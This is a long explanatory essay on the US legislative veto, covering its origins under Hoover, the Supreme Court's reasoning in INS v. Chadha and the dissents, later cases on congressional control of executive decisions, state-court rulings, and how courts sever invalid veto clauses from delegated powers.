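# Congressional approval and disapproval of individual executive decisions after INS v. Chadha

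## What is a legislative veto, and where did it come from?

A legislative veto is a clause in a United States statute that lets one house of Congress, both houses, or a single committee cancel an executive branch decision without passing a new law. Congress wrote the first modern one in 1932 and about 300 more over the next fifty years, covering matters including deportations, arms sales, fuel-economy standards and the use of troops. The Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) made legislative vetoes legally invalid. Congress has since tried to keep a say in particular executive decisions through other means, including waiting periods, special rules for bringing a resolution to a vote, informal clearance by committees, and conditions on funding.

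### Delegated power and the three kinds of resolution

Congress attaches veto clauses to powers it delegates. It cannot settle every tariff, deportation or gas price, so it passes a statute that hands a class of decisions to the President, a department or an agency, usually with some standard for making them. Before 1940, for example, a foreigner facing deportation whose case deserved mercy needed a private bill, a law passed for one named person. In 1940 Congress authorised the Attorney General, who heads the Justice Department, to suspend deportations instead. Because a statute gave him that power, Congress could ordinarily overrule him only by passing another law.

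To become law, a measure must pass both the House of Representatives and the Senate (bicameralism) and then go to the President, who can sign or veto it (presentment). A vetoed measure becomes law only if two thirds of each house vote to pass it again. If every member votes, 34 of the 100 senators or 146 of the 435 representatives can therefore protect a President's decision even when the rest of Congress opposes it. A minority of senators can also block most measures by prolonging debate (the filibuster), because Senate rules set no general time limit on debate and ending it takes 60 votes.

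Congress has three kinds of resolution, and only one of them goes through both steps.

| Measure | Who votes | Does it go to the President? | Is it law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple resolution | One house | No | No |
| Concurrent resolution | Both houses | No | No |
| Joint resolution | Both houses | Yes, unless it proposes a constitutional amendment | Yes, with the same force as a bill |

Congress has used simple and concurrent resolutions since its early days for internal matters, such as setting rules of procedure and disciplining members. The legislative veto was new in giving these resolutions force over people outside Congress.

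The legislative veto came in four main forms. Under a one-house veto, either chamber could act alone. The immigration statute at issue in *Chadha*, for example, required the Attorney General to proceed with a deportation he had suspended if either the House or the Senate passed a simple resolution against the suspension. A two-house veto required a concurrent resolution. Congress used that form in the Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980 to check the rules of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. Under a committee veto, committees could block an action without a vote of either chamber. Statutes of 1944, for example, required the Secretary of the Navy to "come into agreement" with the Naval Affairs Committees before acquiring land.

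In the fourth and rarer form, the "one-and-a-half-house" veto, one house votes to disapprove a decision, and the decision falls if the other house does nothing. The Congressional Research Service's legal survey *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) cites a provision of the federal hazardous-substances law as an example. A few statutes instead let an executive decision take effect only after Congress had approved it by concurrent resolution. The Trade Expansion Act of 1962 required this approval for certain tariffs.

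### Hoover's bargain

Something like the legislative veto existed in the First Congress. The Northwest Ordinance, which Congress re-enacted in 1789, let the governor and judges of the territory north-west of the Ohio River adopt laws that stayed in force unless Congress disapproved. Justice Byron White, dissenting in the Supreme Court's *INS v. Chadha*, wrote that the House voted in 1795 to disapprove nearly all the laws from one territorial session, but the Senate refused to agree. White conceded that this early practice did not settle the constitutional question. An 1867 statute came closer to a committee veto by stopping further payments for furnishing the White House until a joint committee had approved the accounts.

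Scholars generally date the modern legislative veto to 1932, and the idea came from President Herbert Hoover. The fullest history is *The Legislative Veto* (Fisher 1993), written when Fisher was the Congressional Research Service's senior specialist in separation of powers. Hoover wanted to merge and rearrange federal agencies, but he expected Congress to ignore his proposals or amend them beyond recognition. In his first annual message, in 1929, he suggested that Congress delegate the reorganization to him, subject either to a joint committee's approval or to a power of revision within a limited period. The Depression made the idea more attractive. Both parties campaigned in 1932 on cutting spending, and Senator David Reed told his colleagues that "if this country ever needed a Mussolini it needs one now".

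Hoover signed the resulting statute on 30 June 1932. Section 407 required him to send each reorganisation order to Congress. The order would take effect after sixty calendar days, but during that time either house could reject all or part of it by simple resolution. The two houses could also let it take effect sooner by approving it in a concurrent resolution.

Under the normal process, the President would have needed majorities in both chambers for each change, and opponents could have blocked his bill in committee, amended it or filibustered it. Section 407 spared him those obstacles. Congress could give him an unusually large power knowing that a bare majority in one chamber could stop any particular use of it.

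Congress adjourned soon after Hoover signed the law, and by the time it returned in December he had lost the election to Franklin Roosevelt. He issued eleven orders covering some fifty-eight government activities, and the House rejected all of them on 19 January 1933.

Five days later Hoover turned against the device. Hoover (1933), in *Veto of a Bill To Supply Deficiency and Supplemental Appropriations*, objected to a clause that required a joint committee to approve any tax refund above $20,000. His Attorney General, William Mitchell, argued that members of Congress may not approve refunds if doing so is an executive act, and that a committee may not approve them even if it is a legislative act, because a committee cannot make law. Mitchell also went beyond the bill, writing that the one-house veto in section 407 "raises a grave question" about the whole reorganisation provision. The timing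 invites some cynicism about Hoover's motives, but it does not affect the legal argument. The House sustained Hoover's veto by 193 to 158, as Time's *The House* reported, and passed a substitute bill without the committee's power.

Congress accepted Mitchell's argument for a while. On the day before Roosevelt's inauguration, it extended the reorganisation power for two years and dropped the veto, on the motion of a senator who thought Mitchell "probably correct". When Roosevelt asked for a renewal in 1937, he proposed that Congress should be able to stop his plans only by joint resolution, which he could veto. The House refused because its members saw that they would be delegating by simple majority a power they could recover only with two thirds of both chambers. Roosevelt gave way within days, and the Reorganization Act of 1939 contained a two-house veto.

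### From reorganisation plans to agency rules

Legislative vetoes spread quickly during the Second World War. White counted more than thirty wartime statutes that contained them. Section 407 of Hoover's statute had let Congress strike down one order and leave the President's power in place. Under several of the best-known wartime statutes, including the Lend-Lease Act of 1941 and the Emergency Price Control Act of 1942, a concurrent resolution would end the power altogether. Roosevelt's officials defended such a clause before Congress in 1941. But in a private memorandum, Roosevelt told his Attorney General, Robert Jackson, that he had signed Lend-Lease despite "a clearly unconstitutional provision" because the emergency was so great. Jackson published the memorandum in 1953 and explained that Roosevelt had kept quiet to avoid embarrassing supporters who had argued that the clause was valid.

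After the war, Presidents generally accepted vetoes by one or both houses but objected to vetoes by committees. In the 1970s the clauses grew in number and their subjects changed. Chief Justice Warren Burger's majority opinion in *Chadha* quotes a 1977 article by James Abourezk, a Democratic senator, which counted 295 veto procedures in 196 statutes between 1932 and 1975. Five of those statutes date from the 1930s, nineteen from the 1940s, thirty-four from the 1950s and forty-nine from the 1960s. Congress passed the other eighty-nine from 1970 through 1975, and they contained at least 163 of the 295 procedures.

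Distrust of the presidency after Vietnam and Watergate explains part of this growth. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 let Congress end a use of force by concurrent resolution, and a 1974 act let either house stop the President from delaying spending that Congress had appropriated. But Congress also began to use the veto on regulation. *Chevron and Chadha* (Postell 2026) treats the energy act of 1975 as the turning point. A Democratic Congress wanted to give the Ford administration power over oil reserves, oil allocation and fuel economy, and it attached more than a dozen veto clauses. Either house had fifteen days to object to the act's "energy actions". Earlier vetoes had mostly dealt with how the government organized its own offices, whereas these applied to policy choices that affected private firms.

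Members of the House next tried to extend the legislative veto to nearly all agency rules. A 1976 bill would have let either chamber veto a rule within sixty days, but it fell two votes short of the two-thirds majority required under the procedure the House used. Representative Elliott Levitas of Georgia led a second attempt in 1981. England (1981), in *Legislative Veto*, a review for the conservative Heritage Foundation, counted 231 co-sponsors for his bill, a majority of the House. The bill used a one-and-a-half-house veto, in which one chamber could disapprove a rule and the other would have thirty days to overturn that disapproval.

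### The argument before 1983

The legal debate over the legislative veto began before the device existed. In 1854 Isaac Bowman was seeking half-pay owed to his father, and the administration had turned him down. The Senate and the House each passed a resolution referring the claim to the Secretary of the Interior for payment. Attorney General Caleb Cushing advised that the Secretary could ignore both resolutions because neither was a law. He made an exception for cases where a properly enacted law had already subjected an official to the direction of one house, since the President had consented to that arrangement by approving the law.

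Defenders of the legislative veto later relied on much the same idea, arguing that the President had his chance to object when the statute containing the veto clause reached his desk. White took this view in a separate opinion in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a campaign-finance case that the Court decided on other grounds, and he extended it to statutes passed over a presidential veto. The theory needed this extension to cover the War Powers Resolution, which had become law over Richard Nixon's veto. But the extension also weakens the theory, because it treats a President who rejected a statute as having consented to it.

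Levitas preferred to argue that because Congress could withhold a power entirely, it could also delegate it on conditions. Mitchell had anticipated this argument in 1933. He pointed out that, by the same logic, Congress could fund the War Department on condition that a person it chose direct military operations, which nobody thought it could do. Some conditions are impermissible even when Congress need not make the grant at all, so the dispute was whether a veto clause was one of them.

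Supporters also said that a legislative veto doesn't make law, because it leaves things as they were before the agency acted. Theodore Olson replied for the Justice Department in 1981 that any act with the substantive effect of legislation must pass both houses and go to the President, whatever its form. Antonin Scalia, then a Justice Department lawyer and later a Supreme Court justice, had testified in 1976 that Congress may write statutes as detailed as it likes, but once it delegates authority to another branch, that branch has to exercise it.

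Opponents also had practical complaints. Agencies were issuing roughly 9,000 rules a year, and Scalia doubted that members had time to read them. The law professors Harold Bruff and Ernest Gellhorn, who studied existing vetoes over regulations, found that committee staff and agencies negotiated much policy in private, and they expected a general veto to make this worse. Levitas replied that committees already had staff watching the agencies, and that the mere existence of a veto would make officials more careful.

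The record partly supports both sides. Congress rejected 23 of the 115 reorganisation plans that Presidents submitted, according to White's Supreme Court dissent, and one house or the other blocked 65 proposed spending delays. But neither house overturned any of the eleven energy actions submitted under the 1975 act, although several came to a recorded vote. A lack of vetoes could mean neglect or that officials had adjusted their plans in advance. The strongest evidence for the device comes from decisions that, unlike agency rules, reached Congress one at a time and in manageable numbers.

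Presidents' views on the constitutionality of the legislative veto tended to follow their needs. Jimmy Carter wanted reorganisation power in 1977, and his Attorney General, Griffin Bell, wrote an opinion defending the one-house veto that came with it. In 1978 Carter announced that he would treat every legislative veto as a non-binding requirement to notify Congress and wait. When reporters asked Bell that day about a pending arms sale to the Middle East, he said that the President would not be bound by a veto but could choose to respect one out of comity, or courtesy between the branches.

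Courts had begun to disagree by then about whether legislative vetoes were constitutional. In *Atkins v. United States* (1977) the Court of Claims upheld a one-house veto over the President's recommendations on federal salaries, reasoning that Congress may attach conditions to the power it delegates, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. In 1982 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down a one-house veto over natural-gas pricing rules, then the two-house veto over the FTC, then a committee veto. An appeals court in California had already ruled for Jagdish Chadha, a former student whose deportation the House had ordered by simple resolution. That court limited its reasoning to vetoes over individual cases like his, leaving aside those over agency rules. The Supreme Court took up the question in Chadha's case.

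## What did INS v. Chadha decide, and on what reasoning?

In *INS v. Chadha* the Supreme Court ruled that the House of Representatives could not reverse the Attorney General's decision to let Jagdish Chadha stay in the United States. The House had acted without the Senate and had not sent its resolution to the President. Chief Justice Burger wrote for six of the nine justices, and his opinion was broad enough to invalidate every legislative veto then in force. Justice Lewis Powell agreed only that Chadha should win. Justices Byron White and William Rehnquist dissented.

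### The House vote against Chadha

Chadha, who was of Indian descent, was born in Kenya and came to the United States in 1966 with a British passport and a student visa. The visa expired in June 1972. By then, as Postell explains, he had no right to return to Kenya or Britain. Kenya had given citizenship at independence only to people with a parent born there, and a British statute of 1971 excluded people in his position.

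The Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS), then part of the Justice Department, began deportation proceedings against Chadha in October 1973. He admitted that he had overstayed and asked for a suspension of deportation. The Attorney General could grant one to a person who had lived in the country for seven years, had good moral character and would suffer "extreme hardship" if deported. An immigration judge, acting for the Attorney General, found that Chadha qualified and granted the suspension in June 1974. The INS reported it to Congress, as the statute required. Either house had until the end of the following session to reject the suspension. If neither did, the Attorney General had to cancel the proceedings, and Chadha would become a permanent resident.

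Congress did nothing for a year and a half. On 12 December 1975, a week before the deadline, Representative Joshua Eilberg, who chaired the House subcommittee on immigration, introduced a resolution against Chadha and five others. The House passed it four days later without debate or a recorded vote. According to the Supreme Court, members had not seen the text because nobody had printed it. Eilberg told them, without giving details about any of the six, that the committee had reviewed 340 cases and that these six did not meet the statutory requirements, particularly on hardship.

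Members may not have understood the effect of their vote. When Eilberg brought a similar resolution a year earlier, he left a colleague with the impression that it confirmed what the Attorney General intended to do, when it actually overruled him.

The immigration judge then ordered Chadha deported, saying he had no authority to decide whether the veto was constitutional. When Chadha went to court, the INS took his side, and the House and Senate intervened to defend the statute. Congress argued that the INS had nothing to appeal, since it had already got the ruling it wanted. Burger answered that the INS would still have deported Chadha if the lower court had not stopped it. The justices heard argument twice and decided the case on 23 June 1983.

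### Burger's argument

White had called the legislative veto a valuable political invention. Burger assumed for the sake of argument that it was, but held that a procedure that conflicted with the Constitution was invalid even if it was useful. Article I requires bicameralism and presentment for bills, and another clause extends presentment to every "Order, Resolution, or Vote" that needs the agreement of both houses. The drafters added this clause after James Madison warned that Congress might escape the President's veto by calling a law a resolution.

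Burger used the debates of 1787 and 1788 to explain why these steps mattered. The President's veto lets him defend his office against Congress and protects the public from hasty laws. Dividing Congress into two houses ensures a second round of study and debate. It also settled a dispute between large and small states, because one house would represent the people and the other the states. Burger concluded that the framers had prescribed "a single, finely wrought and exhaustively considered, procedure" for making law.

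White accepted nearly all of this history but disagreed with Burger about whether the House had made law when it voted against Chadha. Congress does some things without the President, such as setting its own rules, so Burger needed a way to identify the acts that require presentment. He adopted the principle, from an 1897 Senate report, that an act's legislative "character and effect" matters more than its form. He wrote that the House resolution was legislative because it was meant to change, and did change, the "legal rights, duties, and relations" of people outside the legislative branch. It obliged the Attorney General to deport Chadha after he had decided to let him stay.

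Burger supported this conclusion by arguing that if the statute had contained no veto clause, neither house, nor both together, could have made the Attorney General deport Chadha without passing a law. Congress had also used a law to give the Attorney General the power to suspend deportations. Burger reasoned that overriding the Attorney General's decision was the same kind of policy choice, so it also required a law.

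His last step concerned the exceptions. The Constitution lets one house act alone, with binding force and free of the President's veto, in four situations:

- the House impeaches officials;
- the Senate tries them;
- the Senate confirms or rejects the President's appointments;
- the Senate approves or rejects treaties.

Burger inferred that when the framers wanted one house to act alone, they said so explicitly in the Constitution. Some of these one-house powers also include a safeguard, since the Senate needs a two-thirds vote to convict an official or approve a treaty.

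Burger's opinion also rejected the older theory that a President consents to a veto clause by signing the statute that contains it. He wrote that a signature cannot make an unconstitutional clause valid, and that Presidents often sign bills despite objecting to parts of them. He added that Congress still had other means of control, including expiry dates on delegated powers, reporting requirements and waiting periods.

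Burger's test is too broad if read literally. A congressional subpoena alters the legal duties of the person who receives it, yet nobody thinks the President must sign subpoenas. The Congressional Research Service reports that some lower courts have warned against a literal reading for this reason. The comparison with a statute that had no veto clause deals with subpoenas better, because each house can issue them without such a clause, but neither could have ordered a deportation without one.

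### Powell's narrower ground

Powell thought the Court should not strike down hundreds of statutory provisions to decide one man's case. In his view the House had acted as a court, because it had decided that six named people failed a statutory test rather than laying down a general rule. The framers had watched state legislatures decide private disputes in the 1780s, and they banned bills of attainder (laws that punish particular people without a trial) partly to stop this.

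The House did not have to give Chadha a hearing, the right to a lawyer or a decision under established rules, all of which an agency or court would have owed him. Powell said that the effect on Chadha's rights would have been no different in principle if a court had acquitted him of a crime and one house of Congress had then found him guilty.

The record supports this description. Powell's reasoning would have left open whether vetoes over agency rules or government reorganisation were valid, but it could still apply to a vote against one named party, such as an AI company.

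Burger replied that the comparison with a court was imperfect because no court could have reviewed the suspension. The suspension favoured Chadha, so nobody had both a reason and a right to appeal. Powell thought this was irrelevant because the House had judged an individual without the protections of an impartial tribunal, whether or not a tribunal would have heard the case. No other justice joined his opinion.

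### White's dissent

White wrote that without the veto Congress faced "a Hobson's choice". It could refuse to delegate and attempt the "hopeless task" of writing laws specific enough for every circumstance, or it could delegate and give up control of policy. The INS had itself struggled to be that specific about immigration. In 1979 it proposed a list of factors for its officers to weigh when exercising discretion under several other provisions, but it dropped the proposal in 1981 because it could not foresee all the factors that might matter.

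White also denied that the House had changed the law. Under the statute, he argued, Chadha remained deportable until the Attorney General and both houses had agreed to let him stay. The Attorney General agreed by suspending the deportation, and each house could agree by letting the deadline pass. If any of the three objected, Chadha's status stayed as it was. The old private bills had worked in much the same way, since a bill failed if either house refused to pass it. By this reasoning a one-house veto was easier to defend than a two-house veto, and White accepted that implication.

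Burger answered that the Constitution requires both houses to pass a law, and that they cannot enact an executive proposal "by mere silence". White replied that courts often treat congressional inaction as approval, and that voters can punish inattentive legislators.

Much of this exchange depends on whether the suspension was only a recommendation, which the House declined to accept, or a decision made under delegated power, which the House reversed. The wording of the statute favours White, because the Attorney General could not cancel the deportation until Congress's time to object had run out. But it is hard to believe that both houses considered and approved the other 334 suspensions in the committee's batch merely because neither voted against them.

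White's more damaging argument was about delegation. Agencies issue rules that bind the public with the force of law, without a vote by either house or the President's signature. The Court allowed Congress to delegate this power if it supplied an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and had accepted principles as loose as "public interest". It had found an unconstitutional delegation in only two cases, both in 1935. It had also upheld a statute under which limits on the marketing of crops took effect only if the affected farmers voted for them. White saw no reason why Congress could give farmers a veto but could not keep one for itself.

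Many agency rules look legislative under Burger's own test, because they alter the rights and duties of people outside Congress. Burger answered in footnote 16 that an official who acts under a statute is executing the law, even when the result resembles lawmaking. The official cannot go beyond what the statute permits, courts can decide whether he has done so, and Congress can take the power away. A one-house veto is not subject to those checks, so it needs the checks in Article I.

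This is a reasonable answer for many agency rules. A company can challenge a rule in court for exceeding the agency's authority. The company would have little basis for challenging a one-house veto, because statutes generally gave the houses no standard to apply.

The answer fits poorly with the decision before the Court. Six footnotes later, in his reply to Powell, Burger wrote that he knew of no case in which a federal court had reviewed a suspension of deportation. White pointed out this contradiction and added that a veto cannot go beyond the statute either, since it can only cancel what an official has proposed. And when a statute requires little more of an agency than to serve the public interest, judges have few standards for reviewing the agency's decisions.

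Burger therefore distinguished agencies from Congress by who had acted and what checks that actor faced. Under his test, whether an action is legislative depends only on its effects, so the test does not explain the distinction. White's objection exposed this gap, but it did not show that Congress could act by a vote without the President.

### How far the ruling reaches

Chadha's case involved a one-house veto over an official who answered to the President. Within two weeks, the Court extended the result to two-house vetoes and to independent agencies, which Congress had set up to work at some distance from the President. On 6 July 1983, it affirmed without opinion the Washington appeals court's decisions against the one-house veto over natural-gas pricing and the two-house veto over FTC rules (*Consumers Union v. FTC*). A two-house veto, which takes the form of a concurrent resolution,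 satisfies bicameralism but not presentment.

White (1983), in *Process Gas Consumers Group v. Consumer Energy Council*, called the outcome "hardly surprising" after *Chadha* but accused the majority of "constitutional myopia" about independent agencies. He also noted that the natural-gas statute was a compromise the two houses had reached only after months of deadlock.

*Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) concerned a 1985 deficit-control law that gave the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's auditing office, the power to determine spending cuts that the President would then have to carry out. Congress did not vote on the cuts, so the law contained no legislative veto in the ordinary sense. But Congress could remove the Comptroller General from office, so the Court concluded that Congress controlled him. The Court classed his work as executing the law because it involved judging facts and interpreting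 the statute.

According to the Congressional Research Service, *Bowsher* is best understood as resting on a separate principle from bicameralism and presentment. *Chadha* requires Congress to follow those procedures when it makes law, whereas *Bowsher* bars Congress and officers under its control from carrying out the law. After Congress has passed a statute, the Court said in *Bowsher*, "its participation ends", and it can control how the executive applies the statute only by passing another one.

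Congress tested both principles in a 1986 statute that transferred management of Washington's National and Dulles airports to a regional authority and let a Board of Review disapprove the authority's decisions. The board consisted of nine members of Congress, whom the statute described as serving "in their individual capacities" on behalf of airport users. The board allowed a plan for improvements at National Airport to go ahead, and its opponents, who expected more noise and pollution, sued.

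In *Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority v. Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the board's power was unconstitutional whatever capacity its members claimed to serve in. The reasoning closely resembled Attorney General Mitchell's advice to Hoover in 1933. If the power was executive, agents of Congress could not hold it, and if it was legislative, Congress had to use it by passing a law.

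Congress replaced the board's veto with a power to make recommendations. If the airport authority rejected one, it had to report to Congress and wait up to sixty days before acting. Eight of the nine board members still came from Congress. The Washington appeals court struck down this version too, in *Hechinger v. Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority*, largely because the board could impose a delay that the authority could not override. Congress abolished the board in 1996.

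Two other appeals courts had accepted a more limited delay. Under a 1984 statute, a losing bidder for a government contract can protest to the Comptroller General, and the contract generally stops while he considers the protest. The agency can proceed in compelling circumstances and does not have to follow his recommendation. One of the courts said that Congress may affect how officials carry out a law but may not control it. The Supreme Court has not ruled on delays of this kind.

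*Chadha* is based on the federal Constitution and does not bind state courts when they interpret their state constitutions. Several state courts had reached similar conclusions before 1983, including Alaska's supreme court in 1980 and New Jersey's in 1982. Michigan's supreme court followed *Chadha*'s reasoning in *Blank v. Department of Corrections* (2000).

Wisconsin's supreme court did so in *Evers v. Marklein* (2025). State law allowed a joint legislative committee to block or suspend agency rules, and the committee had repeatedly held up a rule against conversion therapy, which tries to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. The court held that the committee was altering the legal rights and duties of people outside the legislature without a vote of both houses or presentment to the governor. It departed from its 1992 decision, which had upheld temporary suspensions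 by the committee.

Idaho's supreme court took the opposite view in *Mead v. Arnell* (1990). It reasoned that agency rules rank below statutes, so the legislature could reject one by concurrent resolution without making or repealing a law. In 1992, New Jersey's voters instead added a legislative veto over agency rules to the state constitution.

### Postell's case for overruling Chadha

Postell makes an argument close to Idaho's and applies it to Congress. He begins with the nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress may not give away its legislative power. Courts have kept the doctrine in name but upheld very broad statutes, on the theory that an agency does not legislate when it fills in the details. Postell argues that the theory must also apply when Congress reverses an agency's decision. If the Attorney General did not make law when he suspended Chadha's deportation, the House did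 not make law when it reversed him, so it did not need the agreement of the Senate or the President. If both decisions were lawmaking, Congress should never have been able to delegate the first one.

White had treated both decisions as legislative in substance and asked the Court to tolerate both. Postell thinks the view that neither was legislative fits the Court's current doctrine better. He relies in particular on *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which ended the courts' practice of accepting an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Court also said in that case that words such as "appropriate" may give the agency discretion. Postell argues that no legal meaning then remains for a court to discover. In his view, the agency is choosing among permitted policies, and Congress could change the choice without changing the law. He suggests calling such choices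 "specification", a term he takes from the law professor Ilan Wurman.

Postell sees *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) as evidence of the harm done by *Chadha*. The case was about tariffs the President had imposed under a 1977 emergency-powers act. The act originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution. Without that legislative veto, Congress needs a law that the President is likely to refuse to sign. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in the case that once courts have read a power into a doubtful statute, it "may prove almost impossible for Congress to retrieve". He did not mention *Chadha*, but Postell argues that his concern depends on the loss of the legislative veto.

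The strongest reply to Postell is *Bowsher*. If Postell is right that the House made no law when it voted against Chadha, then the House was applying an existing statute to particular people. That looks like execution, and the Court has said that Congress cannot execute the laws. Calling the activity "specification" does not remove the difficulty, because the Comptroller General was also interpreting a statute and using judgment within its limits, and the Court held that an officer under Congress's control could not do that.

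Postell answers that specification falls somewhere between making law and mechanically carrying it out, so either branch can do it. To accept this answer, the Court would have to abandon *Bowsher* and much of the airports ruling along with *Chadha*. Postell would prefer that the Court enforce the nondelegation doctrine, and he defends the veto only as the logical consequence of its refusal to do so. His criticism of footnote 16 as circular has force, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh repeated the footnote's argument in a 2025 concurrence, in a case where the Court again declined to strike down a broad delegation.

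## What becomes of a delegated power when its veto clause is struck down?

When a court strikes down a veto clause, it must also decide whether the clause is severable, meaning that the delegated power can survive without it. If it is, the executive keeps the power and Congress loses its check. If not, the court strikes down the power too, and the executive has to ask Congress for a new statute. Courts have usually severed the clause, which leaves the executive with more freedom than Congress voted to give it.

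### Why severability decided Chadha's standing

Congress argued in *Chadha* that if the veto clause was invalid, so was the Attorney General's power to suspend deportations. The Attorney General would then never have had authority to let Chadha stay, and the INS would have to deport him even if he won. To sue in federal court, a person needs standing, which requires, among other things, that a favourable ruling would probably remedy the injury. Congress therefore argued that Chadha lacked standing because no ruling could help him. This led the Supreme Court to consider first whether the clause could be severed from the power. It held that it could, so a victory would cancel the deportation order and Chadha could sue.

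Burger relied mainly on a sentence in the immigration statute providing that if any "particular provision" was held invalid, the rest would be unaffected. He presumed that Congress meant this to cover the veto, and he thought the history supported him. In 1937 a sponsor of reform complained that the House had spent five and a half hours on four private bills without finishing any of them. The 1940 act let the two houses reverse a suspension of deportation by concurrent resolution. In 1948 Congress required both houses to approve each suspension. In 1949 the House Judiciary Committee reported that it could not cope with thousands of cases a year, and in 1952 Congress adopted the one-house veto. Burger found too little evidence that Congress would have returned to private bills if it had known the veto was invalid. The statute could also work without the veto, because the Attorney General would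 still report each suspension and Congress could still pass a law against it before the deadline.

Justice Rehnquist, joined by White, drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. The executive had asked several times for complete discretion over suspensions, and Congress had always refused. Rehnquist argued that the veto limited the power, so removing the veto enlarged it. He cited decisions from 1886 and 1922 that refused to enlarge statutes in this way. In his view, the Court was allowing suspensions in a class of cases where Congress had never agreed to them.

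Rehnquist had the stronger historical argument, since every version of the power from 1940 onwards came with a check. But his approach would have made veto clauses hard to challenge, because anyone who depended on a suspension, as Chadha did, would lose it by defeating the veto. People harmed by a delegated power, by contrast, want it struck down. The airlines, cities and mining companies that brought the main later cases all argued against severing the veto clause.

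### The test in Alaska Airlines v. Brock

The general test comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Alaska Airlines, Inc. v. Brock* (1987). When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it required established carriers to give hiring preference to airline workers who lost their jobs. The Secretary of Labor could issue regulations to carry out this duty, but either house of Congress could veto them. Fourteen airlines argued that the veto was unconstitutional and that the hiring duty had to be struck down with it.

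A unanimous Court rejected the argument. Under the ordinary rule, a court drops the invalid part of a statute if the remainder can operate as a law, unless it is evident that Congress would not have enacted the remainder alone. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that whether the remainder can operate reveals little when the invalid part is a legislative veto. Congress always expected the statute to operate as long as neither house objected, so almost any statute can operate without its veto clause.

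The more useful question is whether the statute would still work as Congress intended. Blackmun told courts to consider how much the veto mattered to the original bargain and what kind of power Congress had delegated. He wrote that some delegations may have been "so controversial or so broad" that Congress would not have made them without strong oversight. If the statute contains a severability clause, a court presumes that the power survives unless there is "strong evidence" that Congress intended otherwise. A court may not treat the lack of such a clause as a sign that the power should fall.

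This test was easy to apply in the airlines' case. Congress had placed the hiring duty directly on the carriers and spelled out most of its details, so the Secretary's regulations would contain little that Congress might want to veto. The Senate had voted 85 to 7 against removing the worker protections. The only member who mentioned the veto in the debates was Elliott Levitas, the legislative veto's leading advocate in the House, and he had earlier praised a version of the bill without one. The Secretary also had to send regulations to committees and wait thirty days before issuing them, so Congress would still have time to respond.

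### Spending deferrals and the Grand Canyon

The clearest example of a power that fell with its veto is the President's power to delay spending. Two months before *Alaska Airlines*, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, struck down section 1013 of the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 in *City of New Haven v. United States* (1987). That section let the President defer spending until the end of the fiscal year unless either house objected. The court distinguished two kinds of deferral. A "programmatic" deferral is made to run a project sensibly, as when bad weather holds up a highway. A "policy" deferral replaces Congress's spending decision with the President's own, as when he delays the money because he thinks the highway is inflationary.

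Ronald Reagan had failed to persuade Congress to make deep cuts in four housing programmes in its 1986 budget. In February 1986 he deferred their funds instead, citing section 1013. Cities and community groups sued. Congress soon passed a law releasing the money, and Reagan signed it, but the D.C. Circuit still ruled on section 1013 because the administration expected to use it again.

The administration's best argument rested on the structure of the 1974 act. A permanent cancellation of funds needed Congress's approval, whereas a deferral took effect unless one house objected. Government lawyers argued that Congress therefore regarded deferrals as acceptable by default. The court answered that the House had preferred this arrangement because it did not want to approve hundreds of routine delays each year, and because one house could easily stop any delay that mattered. Without the veto,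 Congress would have to legislate twice to get its own money spent. Congress had written the act in anger at presidents who refused to spend appropriated funds, and the court thought it "simply untenable" that the same Congress would have given the President that power without a check.

The court therefore struck down all of section 1013, although the President could still make programmatic deferrals under an older statute. Congress wrote the ruling into law later in 1987. The conference report, reproduced by Budget Counsel (2016), noted that the court had removed the President's only statutory authority for policy deferrals. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *What Is a Legal Deferral Under the Impoundment Control Act?* (2025) lists three permitted reasons for a deferral, including the need to provide for contingencies.

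A dispute over public land had the opposite result. A 1976 statute lets the Secretary of the Interior "withdraw" federal land, closing it to uses such as new mining claims. A withdrawal of 5,000 acres or more can last up to twenty years, and Congress reserved the power to end it by concurrent resolution within ninety days. In January 2012 Secretary Ken Salazar withdrew about a million acres near the Grand Canyon, largely to protect the area's water from uranium mining. Congress passed no resolution to end the withdrawal. Mining interests sued, arguing that the veto clause was invalid and that the power to make large withdrawals was therefore invalid too.

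In *Yount v. Salazar* (2013), Judge David Campbell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona found the veto clause unconstitutional but upheld the executive's power to withdraw land. Because the statute contained a severability clause, he required strong evidence that Congress would have refused to delegate the power without a veto. The mining groups had some evidence of this, since the 1976 statute had repealed the executive's older implied authority to withdraw land, along with 29 earlier grants of power, and allowed withdrawals "only in accordance with the provisions and limitations" of the relevant section.

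Campbell gave more weight to the public-land commission whose 1970 report had led to the statute. The commission wanted Congress to reserve large permanent withdrawals for itself and delegate the rest under clear guidelines, but it did not recommend a legislative veto. The mining groups replied that Congress must have found those guidelines inadequate, since it added a veto. Campbell thought it equally plausible that Congress would have followed the commission's advice and delegated the power without a veto. Because striking down the Secretary's power required strong evidence, equal plausibility was enough to preserve it.

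In *National Mining Association v. Zinke* (2017), the Ninth Circuit affirmed the district court's decision. The statute still required public notice, an opportunity for a hearing and the consent of other agencies that managed the land, and Congress had never used its veto over a large withdrawal. The National Mining Association asked the Supreme Court whether the power could survive without the check Congress had attached to it, but the Court declined to hear the case.

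Congress wanted to restrain the executive when it passed both statutes, so that motive alone cannot explain the different results. The deferral section did little except give Congress a veto over a practice it disliked, whereas the land statute had other purposes, other limits, and a severability clause. The severability clause may have mattered most. Drafters routinely include such clauses, often without thinking about any particular check, yet a clause can require challengers to prove what an earlier Congress would have done in circumstances it never considered.

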